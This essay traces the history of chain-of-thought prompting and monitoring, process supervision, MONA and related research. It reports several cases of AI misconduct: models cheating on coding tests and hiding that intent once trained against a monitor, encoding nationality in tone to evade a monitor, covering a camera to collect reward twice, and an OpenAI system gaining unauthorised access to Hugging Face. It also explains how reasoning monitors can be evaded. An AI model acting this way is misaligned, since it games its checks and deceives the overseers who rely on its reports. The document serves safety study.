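Soares writes that MIRI tried to run its project on visible thoughts privately in mid-2021, because training on them might also make models more capable. He expected modest gains, such as more coherent stories, but thought the method might spread to other tasks. MIRI's policy in such cases was to try the work privately first. It went public because progress was too slow and others were already publishing similar results.

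About half a year before Google's paper, MIRI had the idea of training a model to produce visible thoughts. Players had already got GPT-3 to show its working a year before that, and Soares does not claim that anyone at MIRI found the prompting trick before the players did.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), from Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, makes a stronger claim about secrecy. It uses chain-of-thought prompting as an example of how keeping a discovery within a small circle can slow AI down. It says the technique took a few years to spread beyond people around AI Dungeon, and that companies improved their models significantly once they learned of it. When a commenter asked for evidence, the reply was that several sources had told the same story and that people had kept the idea from spreading for a significant time.

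This is hard to reconcile with the public record. Robertson posted his experiment on an open forum in the summer of 2020, and Gwern highlighted the trick on his website. Some people may have chosen not to promote it, but it was not a secret. The commenter also doubted that the delay mattered, since labs had discussed the idea internally many times and it became popular at about the time models became good enough to use it. Wei and colleagues found that smaller models performed worse with chain-of-thought prompting, which supports the point about timing.

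Private discussions at labs leave few traces, so people may well have had the idea of chain of thought, and of using it for safety, earlier than any document shows. Researchers in San Francisco and London probably talked about reading models' reasoning well before most of them published on it. Those conversations might change who deserves credit, but without a record there is no way to tell who influenced whom.

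### From better answers to oversight

Safety researchers wanted something like a readable chain of thought before the technique had a name. In 2021, Hendrycks and others argued in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* that people could monitor models more effectively if outputs honestly reflected what the models understood. Monitoring matters because tests before release cover only a limited number of situations, and some of the worst failures may be rare and appear only in use.

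Tamera Lanham connected this wish to the new prompting methods in 2022, while she was in a training programme for alignment researchers. She began from the fact that step-by-step prompting had made models better at logical problems, citing the Google work among other examples. She then proposed using the written steps for oversight, which would require three things:

- Tests of whether the written reasoning is authentic, meaning that the model really uses it and that no objectionable reasoning is going on elsewhere.
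- Models that pass those tests and are still good enough to compete with ordinary ones.
- A way to act on what the reasoning contains, either by blocking outputs that follow from bad reasoning or by training the model to reason acceptably.

For the second of these, she suggested giving a model fewer layers. A language model passes each piece of text through a stack of layers that each do part of the calculation. A model with fewer layers can do less before it has to write something down, so it relies more on what it writes. It might also perform worse, and Lanham did not claim to know whether longer written reasoning would make up the difference.

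Commenters found serious problems with the proposal. One argued that an AI might destroy people as a side effect of some huge project without ever thinking about them, as people have wiped out species by changing their habitat. An overseer looking for hostile thoughts would find none. Lanham replied that she was trying to prevent one kind of failure, in which a model reasons its way to deception or seeking power, and that others would remain. Another commenter warned that rewarding correct conclusions would push the reasoning away from ordinary language, since a model could pack more information into each word if people didn't have to understand it. Developers of reasoning models later adopted this kind of reward.

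Lanham later worked on the idea at Anthropic. In November 2023, Silen Naihin and colleagues published what seems to be the first working version in *Testing Language Model Agents Safely in the Wild*. They built a monitor for AutoGPT, a program that lets a language model pursue a goal over many steps with little help. The monitor read the model's written thoughts as well as its actions, and the thoughts helped it catch unsafe behaviour, including unsafe code.

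Very little followed for more than a year. One likely reason is that most models did not depend much on their chains of thought. A large review in September 2024 found that chain-of-thought prompting mostly helped with maths, logic and code, even in the best models it covered. If a model can misbehave without writing any reasoning first, monitoring its reasoning is of little use.

### Reasoning models make the idea practical

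That changed with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which the company announced in the same month. OpenAI chose not to show users o1's raw chains of thought. Willison, a software developer, quotes the company's reasons in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*. They included user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* quotes a more ambitious statement from the launch, that a faithful and legible chain would let OpenAI "read the mind" of the model. Safety was therefore one of the stated motives, but hiding the text also stopped competitors from training their own models on it. Willison disliked the decision because he wanted to understand the models he was building on.

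Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI gave the clearest demonstration in March 2025, in a paper that introduced the term "CoT monitoring". They found that OpenAI's reasoning models sometimes cheated on programming tasks during training, and often wrote down that they were going to. In one case, a model wrote that a real solution would be hard, but that the tests checked only one function and it could make that function always report success. An older model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning and flagged the cheating.

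Baker's team also tried to remove the bad thoughts through training. This may have reduced the cheating somewhat, but it also taught the model to cheat without writing down its intention. One commenter recalled discussing this risk in 2023 and thought others probably had earlier. The result counts against Lanham's suggestion of training models to reason acceptably, because a monitor that helps train a model can become less useful for watching it. Baker's team strongly recommended leaving the reasoning alone.

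Four months later, 41 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations published a plan for the field, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). They included Irving, who had started OpenAI's first team for training language models with RLHF. The researchers call readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety and give two reasons to expect a monitor to find something useful in it.

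The first is that models need to write things down to do hard tasks. Nearly all leading language models use a design called the transformer, in which information moves upward through the layers and can return to an earlier layer only through the text. When the model writes a word, that word goes back in at the first layer, and the calculation can continue from there. A model with 100 layers can do at most 100 layers of work in sequence before it writes a word. If it writes 1,000 words of reasoning, counting each word as one token, it can do up to 100,000. A model doing a task that takes thousands of steps in sequence must therefore write down some of its working.

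The second reason is that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk about the agenda, adds that models often fail to keep information out of their reasoning when told to. But different training could remove this tendency.

Korbak and colleagues also explain why the reasoning of these newer models may be more revealing than the chains of thought that people got from prompting alone. An ordinary chatbot's training rewards text that looks helpful and harmless, and this affects any reasoning it writes. Developers usually train reasoning models on whether the final answer is correct, without grading the steps, so training puts less pressure on the reasoning to look good. Process supervision grades the steps, which rewards the model for making them look acceptable, although some people hoped this method would make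 AI safer. The 41 researchers do not rule it out, because it might also teach models to reason more safely, but they want developers to measure how it affects monitoring.

In July 2026, many of the people working on monitoring met for a workshop, where the general view was that they had been lucky. Chain of thought had survived because it made models better at hard tasks, and it also happened to make them easier to monitor.

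Since then, safety research has also influenced how companies train their models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers avoid training chains of thought to "look nice", other things being equal. Developers can go against this advice by accident. Redwood Research, a safety research group, describes in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* how Anthropic mistakenly let the training signal depend on the reasoning of its Claude Mythos Preview model in about 8% of training episodes. This was at least the second such accident at the company. Some studies, including DeepSeek's work on R1, also suggest that keeping reasoning readable makes models slightly less effective.

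### Can people trust what a model writes?

A chain of thought can be useful to the model and still give a misleading account of how it reached its answer. For example, if someone asks a multiple-choice chemistry question and adds that a professor thinks the answer is C, the model may choose C because of this remark, then write a plausible explanation that never mentions the professor. Researchers call such reasoning unfaithful, and several studies since 2023 have found it in models.

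In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) conclude that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. Because it seems transparent, it could lead people to trust a model more than they should. This is a strong objection to Lanham's original hope, which required some assurance that no important reasoning was hidden, and a reason to doubt OpenAI's talk of reading a model's mind.

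This objection has less force against using the text as one warning signal among several, because an incomplete record can still reveal some bad behavior. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), the evaluation group METR reports experiments suggesting that the reasoning might contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. The two positions are compatible. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, co-wrote both the paper by Barez and colleagues and the 41-author agenda, and Korbak and colleagues themselves say that a chain of thought is an incomplete account of a model's reasoning.

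More seriously, a monitor may find nothing because a harmful task was easy enough for the model to do without writing anything revealing. Finding nothing is somewhat reassuring when the task is hard enough to require a lot of written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think many of the worst harms, such as a model secretly copying itself to another computer, would currently take extended planning. But they leave open whether this is true of all of them, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with important decisions. A model could also use ordinary words in a way that people can't decode, or write harmless reasoning while doing the rest internally.

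Another problem is that outsiders usually cannot see the raw text. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its systems had gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test of hacking ability. OpenAI did not immediately release the system's reasoning, so outsiders could not tell whether a monitor would have caught the attack early.

### Reasoning that never reaches the page

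Models are also getting better at working without a chain of thought. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff measure tasks by how long they take and find that the length of task models can complete without written reasoning has doubled roughly every year. With it, that length has doubled every few months, so the longest tasks still depend on written reasoning. But a task that once required written reasoning may not require it a year later.

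A change in design could speed this up. In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used "recurrent depth", also called opaque recurrence. This generally means running information through some of the same layers several times before the model writes each word. If the 100-layer model above ran half its layers four times, it could do 250 layers of work before each word. That is far fewer than the 100,000 it does when writing 1,000 words, so with limited recurrence it would still depend on text for long problems, though with enough repetition it might hardly need text.

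Korbak and colleagues had listed designs of this kind as a threat to monitoring in their 2025 agenda. Three of them were soon arguing about a real case, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026). Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, said he was "extremely concerned", though he did not know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt feared that OpenAI would scale the technique up until nearly all the reasoning was hidden. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that preserving and using chain-of-thought monitoring was a core goal of the company's research.

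The reported use in Astra was limited, so the immediate loss may be small. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz was more worried about the precedent. He thought OpenAI was endangering a taboo that it and Anthropic had worked to establish, and that laws might be needed to stop companies from competing to abandon readable reasoning.

Less readable reasoning would also make safety tests harder to interpret. Models sometimes detect that they are being tested, which can change how they behave. Korbak and colleagues point out that reading the reasoning can help developers notice when a test may not reflect ordinary use.

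## Who proposed process supervision, and what became of it?

Christiano and other safety researchers proposed a strict form of process supervision, in which the training signal doesn't depend on results at all. The ordinary form, in which people or models grade each step of a solution, grew out of work on getting language models to solve maths problems, and safety researchers did only part of that work. In 2023 OpenAI published impressive results for the ordinary form and defended it partly with arguments for the strict one, which helps explain why people confuse the two. Two years later DeepSeek showed that a company could build a strong reasoning model without either form.

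### Approval instead of results

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an AI for what happens after it acts. Suppose a company trains an AI to write its advertisements and rewards it whenever sales rise. If false claims about a rival raise sales, training will reinforce them, even if nobody at the company notices they are false. The company could instead have a manager score each advertisement before it runs. Training would then reinforce a false claim only if it impressed the manager.

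Christiano described agents of this kind in a 2014 essay, a year before his first post on RLHF. He called them approval-directed agents because they choose the action their overseer would rate most highly instead of the action that leads to the best result. In both the essay and his work on RLHF, a person judges an action by how good its consequences are likely to be. In 2020 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind developed a more formal version of the idea, designed to keep an AI from tampering with the feedback it learns from.

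The idea reached more people through Ought, a nonprofit lab that was building Elicit, an AI research assistant. In April 2022 Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun set it out in Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. They point out that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, not because they had launched a hundred such telescopes and kept the best design. Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted to build AI systems the same way, by breaking a task into steps that people understand and supervising each step.

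They had two reasons. Some of the most important tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy over decades, produce results too late to learn from. And a powerful AI that learns from results will eventually find ways to manipulate the measurements, for example by compromising sensors or corrupting institutions.

Stuhlmüller and Byun were not confident that process supervision would prevail. Developers can almost always improve a system's score on some measure by training the whole system on that measure, and research on vision and language had already moved toward such training. They also thought that DeepMind and OpenAI were better equipped to train on results than to collect feedback on steps. They wrote that for any new ideas in the post, "credit primarily goes to Paul Christiano and Jon Uesato".

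A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether Ought's Elicit might help capabilities research more than safety research. Ought replied that Elicit contributed somewhat to capabilities, but that it expected the benefits to be greater, because Elicit would improve thinking about catastrophic risks and shift the field towards designs that are easier to align.

### Karnofsky's version

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, had a somewhat different version in mind. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* (2023), describes needing many hours and a 7,000-word exchange of comments with Karnofsky to understand it. Byrnes believes that Karnofsky got the idea from Christiano. It works like this:

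1. The AI thinks about what to do next, perhaps for hours, with no access to the internet or to people.
2. It proposes a single action, such as sending a particular email.
3. For a small share of proposals, people stop the AI and judge how reasonable the proposal looks before anyone carries it out.
4. Training uses that judgment to adjust only the thinking that led to this proposal, and leaves all earlier steps alone.

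Byrnes first assumed that process supervision was meant to limit how much hidden thinking the AI could do, and he thinks this may be true of Ought's version. Karnofsky's version allows five hours of thinking that nobody can read. It is meant to prevent a specific accident, in which an AI takes a small, harmful action to gain power, gets better results because of it, and so learns to do more of the same.

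Byrnes agrees that the method would prevent this. He accepts that it would also train the AI to make its proposals look better than they are, but considers this much less dangerous than training it to seize power. He has two main objections. The first is that an AI that becomes very good at planning in private might develop goals of its own, and its first harmful proposal could be one that nobody audits. The second is that he expects a very large alignment tax, possibly so large that the AI "just plain can't do anything of significance", because an AI trained this way can never learn from trying something in the world and seeing whether it works. Byrnes says his view depends on advanced AI learning somewhat as a human brain does, which he expects, and may not apply to language models.

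### MONA

Researchers at Google DeepMind ran the first thorough experiments on the strict idea. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call their method "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The myopic part is the training, which at each step ignores everything that happens later. The overseer supplies the foresight, by judging how useful the step is likely to be. When training adjusts a step, it tries to maximise

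ordinary reinforcement learning: reward now + expected rewards from all later steps

MONA: reward now + overseer's approval of this step

In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for thoroughness. Suppose a thorough set of tests and a trivial set both score 1.0, and the model's program then scores 0.6 on the thorough tests and 1.0 on the trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the total, which is 1.6 with thorough tests and 2.0 with trivial ones, so it teaches the model to write trivial tests. MONA bases the reward for writing tests only on the tests' own score, which is 1.0 either way, so the model gains nothing from trivial tests.

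The real models behaved much like this. The one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning got a higher measured score but did worse on high-quality tests that the researchers had kept back. The model was already good at programming, so Farquhar and colleagues had to prompt it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for training to improve it. They suspect that the prompt affected what it learned.

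In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten version alone. The researchers designed the synthetic data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances fairly neutrally, but wrote of an otherwise identical English teacher that her extremely low margin needed "careful consideration". With MONA, the model did not learn to do this, and its decisions did not depend on nationality.

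In a third experiment, an agent in a simple simulated grid earned a reward for each block it pushed into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the task after one block. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to cover the camera with a block and collect the reward twice, while the MONA agent pushed in one block as intended.

Farquhar and colleagues also tried a shortcut for scoring rewritten loan applications, in which a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision and the result served as the approval score. The model soon learned to pass nationality to the frozen copy, again through the tone of the rewrite. The researchers conclude that approval has to depend on whether a step looks good to the overseer, not on outcomes, even simulated ones.

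MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. It also prevents an AI from learning good strategies that its overseer can't recognise as good. During its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move that baffled top players and turned out to be excellent. Farquhar and colleagues think it would be difficult or impossible to train an AI to find such a move with MONA. They don't recommend the method for today's systems, but offer it as preparation for AIs whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

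MONA cites Christiano's 2014 essay for the concept. When Byrnes asked whether MONA was the idea he had heard from Karnofsky, one of its authors said it was. This author recalled getting the idea from Christiano or his blog posts, and also from Uesato, who had probably got it from Christiano. The other authors had got it from this author or Uesato. The idea's path from Christiano to MONA is therefore unusually well documented, and it includes nobody outside AI safety. There is little sign that companies have used MONA to make their products more capable.

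### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Grading individual steps has older and more mixed origins. In 2015, researchers who wanted neural networks to run algorithms trained them to imitate every step of tasks such as sorting. Others had already trained networks on the final output alone.

In 2021 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI published GSM8K, the set of school-level word problems that Google later used to test chain-of-thought prompting. They also trained a checker, a model that read a solution and estimated the probability that its final answer was right. Another model could then write many solutions to a problem, and the checker would pick the one it rated highest. Cobbe's team trained the checker only on whether final answers were right, so this was outcome supervision.

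The next year, Yifei Li and colleagues trained a checker with labels for individual steps. A program produced the labels by comparing the numbers in each step with those in other solutions. The paper's title, *On the Advance of Making Language Models Better Reasoners*, strongly suggests that the goal was to improve models' reasoning.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind ran what they call the first comprehensive comparison of process and outcome supervision on a natural-language task, published as *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They used GSM8K and a 70-billion-parameter language model. People read the model's solutions and marked the first major mistake in each. Steps before the mistake were labelled correct, and the mistake and all later steps incorrect, which gave 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions.

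Uesato's team measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems that the model gets wrong. Trace error is the share of its right answers that include at least one wrong step in the reasoning. In one problem, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model has to work out how many masks he uses in two days. A model trained on final answers correctly answered 12, but one of its steps was "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day".

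The table compares the main approaches. In each, the model generated 96 solutions to every problem, and the final answer was either the most common one or one selected using a reward model.

| How the model learned | How it chose an answer | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human-written steps | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
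| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Reward model trained on outcomes | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human-written steps | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The methods differed much more in how often they reached the right answer through faulty reasoning (trace error) than in how often they got the answer wrong. The trace error rates are rough estimates because raters often disagreed. Outcome supervision also needed far less data per problem, only a final answer of a few tokens, while the written solutions ran to hundreds.

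Uesato and colleagues were surprised that the outcome-trained reward model's judgments of individual steps matched people's judgments more often (85% of the time) than they matched the labels it had learned from (77%). They suspect that recognising a bad step was easier for it than working out the answer. When they used this reward model to train the language model, trace error fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. So outcome labels can produce something close to process supervision, although the researchers warn that this may be specific to maths, where bad reasoning rarely leads to a right answer.

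Uesato and colleagues' paper also contains the strict idea. They imagine an assistant that learns from users' overall satisfaction and therefore nudges users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people judge each action separately, a later change in their preferences does not affect the reward for the action that caused it. The researchers could not test this argument on school maths, where a model has no users to influence. They cite Ought's post for the distinction between process and outcomes, and one of them, Irving, had proposed debate as a way to supervise AI.

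### OpenAI's 800,000 labels

Six months later, OpenAI repeated the comparison on a much larger scale. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used models built on GPT-4 and MATH, a harder set of problems drawn largely from school competitions. Labelers marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. The researchers released about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions as a dataset called PRM800K.

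To get the most from the labelers' time, the researchers mostly gave them solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that reached the wrong answer, so each contained a mistake the model had missed. In smaller experiments, choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as useful.

The finished reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct. To score a whole solution, Lightman and colleagues multiply these probabilities:

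score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

In the example of the baker who makes 6 trays of 12 rolls and sells 45, one solution has the steps 6 × 12 = 72 and 72 − 45 = 27. The reward model might give these steps probabilities of 0.98 and 0.97, for a score of about 0.95. Another solution has the incorrect steps 6 × 12 = 74 and 74 − 45 = 27, which might get probabilities of 0.05 and 0.10, for a score of 0.005. Both solutions end with 27, but the reward model scores the one with correct steps much higher.

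Multiplying the step probabilities penalises long solutions. If every step has a probability of 0.97, a solution with five steps scores 0.86 and one with twenty scores 0.54, even though neither contains an obvious mistake. Lightman and colleagues also tried scoring each solution by its weakest step, which avoids this problem, and got almost the same results.

They tested the reward models by having GPT-4 write up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems. The solution that the process-supervised model ranked highest had the right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the outcome-supervised model. The process-supervised model also did better on recent exams in physics, chemistry, calculus and competition maths (72.9% to 63.8%).

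### Why the two papers seem to disagree

DeepMind found similar final-answer errors under both kinds of supervision, while OpenAI found a clear advantage for process supervision. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI think the results differ mainly because they had about 80 times as many step labels as Uesato's team at DeepMind. In their own experiments, a little process supervision did about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, but process supervision outperformed outcome supervision as the number of labels grew.

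The main OpenAI comparison alone can't settle this, because the two reward models were trained on different solutions. The outcome-supervised model had over ten times as many solutions, and those were not chosen for being misleading. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the solutions were identical and only the labels differed. Having people label everything again would have cost too much, so they used their large process-supervised reward model instead. Process supervision did better at every size they tried, even with small models.

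Harder problems probably helped process supervision too. When most of a model's solutions contain a mistake, marking another one wrong adds little information, but marking where it went wrong is still useful. Only DeepMind measured reasoning errors, so the papers do not disagree about them.

### Was the alignment tax negative?

Lightman and colleagues say process supervision has a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performs better. They hoped this would lead more developers to adopt it. OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), adds the qualification "at least in the math domain".

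The claim about performance is well supported for the task tested, picking the best of many solutions to a maths problem, but it doesn't account for cost. A program could check the final answers at almost no cost, while people had to judge hundreds of thousands of steps by hand. The DeepMind results suggest that a developer with a fixed budget might get more from outcome supervision.

Lightman and colleagues argue that process supervision is safer, but they did not test this experimentally. They say it rewards reasoning that people endorse and is likely to make that reasoning easier to understand. Uesato's results on trace errors give this some support. Lightman and colleagues also call the method "inherently safer" because it does not rely on outcomes as a stand-in for good behaviour, and cite Ought's post. That argument is for keeping outcomes out of training altogether, but the OpenAI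 team used final answers to choose which solutions to label and showed labelers the correct answer to each problem. They also did not use the reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the experiment could not show whether that model would learn to game its feedback.

The strict form of process supervision very probably lowers performance. Farquhar and colleagues write that a MONA agent will, almost by definition, earn less reward than one trained in the ordinary way. OpenAI showed that the ordinary form of process supervision can improve performance, but much of the safety benefit it described comes from the strict form. Korbak and colleagues also worry that grading a model's reasoning may only make the reasoning look acceptable.

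### From MathGen to o1

The researchers who wrote the OpenAI paper had mixed goals. Leike, one of them, led OpenAI's alignment work, and the paper ends with a hope for more alignment research. Lightman was on a team called MathGen. In a July 2023 talk on OpenAI's online forum, he described the team's work as making large language models better at hard reasoning problems. He later told TechCrunch about the team's early days, as quoted in Gizbot's *OpenAI Wants to Develop AI That Understands You Without Being Told*: "We were trying to make the models better at mathematical reasoning".

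People who worked on process supervision went on to help build o1. OpenAI lists 21 "foundational contributors" to o1's reasoning research. Four of them, Lightman, Cobbe, Vineet Kosaraju and Ilya Sutskever, co-wrote *Let's Verify Step by Step*, and a fifth, Francis Song, co-wrote the DeepMind paper. The list also includes Jason Wei, lead author on Google's chain-of-thought paper. According to 陳韋廷 (Chen Wei-ting)'s Chinese-language summary of TechCrunch's reporting, MathGen is now seen as central to OpenAI's development of reasoning models.

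This shows that the project trained people who later built o1, and it may have given them useful data and tools. OpenAI has not published the details of how it rewarded o1, so we don't know whether the model learned from graded steps. The available clues suggest that outcomes mattered a great deal. Baker's team at OpenAI caught reasoning models cheating on programming tests during training, as one would expect if passing the tests earned a reward. The introduction to a podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, describes o1 as a merger of language models with the kind of reinforcement learning behind AlphaGo, which learned from winning and losing games.

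### DeepSeek does without it

DeepSeek's account of R1 is much more detailed. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, that was rewarded only for getting a correct result and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right places, both of which a program checked. During training, its score on AIME, a difficult American maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also began writing longer chains of thought in which it checked its work and tried other approaches, although nobody had graded those steps.

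DeepSeek had also tried step-level reward models, and lists them among its unsuccessful attempts. It gives three reasons:

- Outside tidy maths problems, it is hard to say what counts as one step.
- It is hard to judge whether a step is right. Models may not label steps well enough, and people can't label enough of them.
- A model in training learns to exploit the reward model, and retraining the reward model to keep up takes more computing power and complicates the process.

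This does not contradict OpenAI's results. DeepSeek agrees that a step-level reward model is good at ranking finished solutions, which is what Lightman and colleagues had tested. But when DeepSeek used one in large-scale reinforcement learning, which the OpenAI team had not tried, it found the benefits too small to justify the extra computation. DeepSeek adds that its failure doesn't prove the approach can't work.

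Others also ran into reward hacking. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), an agent's process reward kept rising during training while its success at the task peaked and then fell. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes models that learned to write empty or nonsensical responses that the reward model rated highly. This exploitation began much later with a reward model trained without human step labels than with one trained on them. When the researchers replaced the human labels in PRM800K with labels from their own model, the simplest kind of cheating disappeared. So some of the reward hacking may come from quirks in the labels, which better labels could fix.

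R1 also gives some idea of what would have happened without process supervision. DeepSeek applied its outcome-based method to a small maths model released in August 2024, the month before o1, so that the model could not have picked up reasoning from o1's outputs. After this training, the model scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for a related model of the same size tuned to follow instructions. The basic method also had an independent source in the Self-Taught Reasoner, published by Eric Zelikman and colleagues in 2022. It has a model write many chains of thought and trains it on those that reach the right answer. Uesato and colleagues used this method as their example of outcome supervision. The known route to reasoning models therefore looks more like outcome supervision, which process supervision was meant to replace. Process supervision may still have helped OpenAI get there sooner,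 but nobody outside the company can estimate how much sooner.

### Step labels without people

Researchers continued to work on step-level rewards after R1, as the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes. Much of this work is meant to avoid paying people to label steps. In Math-Shepherd, a method first published in 2023, a model completes a partly finished solution several times. If six of eight attempts reach the right answer, the last step of the partial solution might get a score of 0.75.

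This is process supervision in the ordinary sense because every step gets its own score, but strictly it is outcome supervision, since the scores come entirely from final answers. Farquhar and colleagues specifically exclude this kind of feedback from MONA, and their loan experiment showed that the cheating came back when they based approval on how a frozen model completed the task. Basing scores on outcomes hardly matters for maths problems with a known answer, but for an AI acting in the world it would remove the protection that Christiano and Ought wanted.

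Another source of labels is Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. *LeanPRM* (2026) used Lean to label individual proof steps, then trained a model on those labels to evaluate proofs written in ordinary language. This costs less than hiring experts, and the labels come from a mechanical check instead of another model's output.

### Proofs bring back checking

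Rewarding correct final answers had worked for R1, but the method was limited when it came to proofs. A proof problem usually has no final number to check, and even when it does, a model may reach that number through bad reasoning. DeepSeek addressed this in November 2025, ten months after releasing R1. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report that models trained on final answers often wrote invalid proofs and often accepted invalid proofs as correct.

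Shao and colleagues trained a verifier to list the problems in a proof and give it a score of 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it was fundamentally wrong. Mathematicians scored the first proofs to provide training data. The verifier could exploit this training by predicting the right score and making up problems to justify it, so they trained another model to check whether the problems were real. This raised the average quality of the verifier's reports from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1.

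The verifier's scores then served as rewards for a model that wrote proofs. That model also had to assess its own work, and earned

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

as long as it used the right format. Suppose its proof deserves 0.5. If it says so and describes the flaws accurately, it gets 0.38 for the proof and 0.24 for the assessment, or 0.62 in total. If it claims the proof is perfect, the assessment is off by half a point and earns at most 0.12, so the total is no more than 0.50. The model does better by admitting a flaw than by hiding it, and best of all by fixing the flaw first.

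The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. In the last two rounds of training, the verifier and its checker labelled new proofs without human help. OpenAI's MathGen team had also moved on to proofs. Alex Wei, a member of the team, told Scientific American, in *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, that he had been thinking about proofs for some time before the team attempted the same Olympiad.

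Unlike the earlier method, which scored each step, DeepSeekMath-V2 gives a whole proof one score, which avoids having to define a step. The score still depends on whether the reasoning is sound, as Uesato and Lightman had wanted. In a proof, the reasoning is also the result, so a model has no separate outcome to reach by bad means. Most of the tasks that worried Christiano and Ought do not have this property. A business plan, for example, can read well and still do harm, and a verifier trained on proofs would not help much in judging it.

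## When does a safety origin show that safety research sped AI up?

A safety origin is only the start of the case that safety research sped AI up and did harm by doing so. The full argument has four premises:

1. Safety researchers originated the technique.
2. The technique made AI more capable.
3. Without those researchers, it would have come later.
4. The delay would have been worth having.

The history of who invented each technique can establish only premise 1, but critics of the research need all four premises. People who praise the research also need premises 1 to 3, and disagree with the critics only in thinking it was good to have the technique sooner. If another group would have developed RLHF a month later, safety researchers deserve little blame for the race that followed ChatGPT and little credit for making chatbots helpful.

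In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Habryka complained that people who defended work on RLHF were being inconsistent. He recalled that they had also argued that the work probably wouldn't happen without them, so they could not then excuse its effect on capabilities by saying that others would have done it anyway. Defenders can consistently claim the benefit without the blame if they say that the benefit came from who did the work. Christiano's defence partly takes this form, since he thinks building RLHF taught alignment researchers how to turn ideas into working systems.

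Chain-of-thought prompting made models more capable, but safety researchers did not originate it. Safety researchers originated the strict form of process supervision, but there is little sign that it has made any product more capable. RLHF on large language models is the strongest case that safety research sped AI up, because safety researchers did most of the work and it made the models much more useful. People dispute how long others would have taken to develop it and whether the extra time would have helped.

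### Multiple discovery

Sociologists have long studied whether someone else would have made a given discovery if the original discoverer had not. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that more than one person had made independently. Merton calls such cases "multiples" in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) and says the history of science contains thousands. These cases suggest that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are working on the problem.

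Merton had gone further in 1961, in a passage that *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes. He proposed that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", so the discoveries that need explaining are those that only one person made. For example, many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again.

By this standard, all the techniques in this history look replaceable. *Deep TAMER* came out three months after the 2017 RLHF paper, Böhm's team learned a reward function for summaries the same year OpenAI did, and several groups found chain-of-thought prompting.

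But in 1963 Merton warned that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody has identified well. Historians know who made a discovery, but usually not how many others tried and failed. So they can't say how many people must work on a problem before someone is likely to solve it within a given time.

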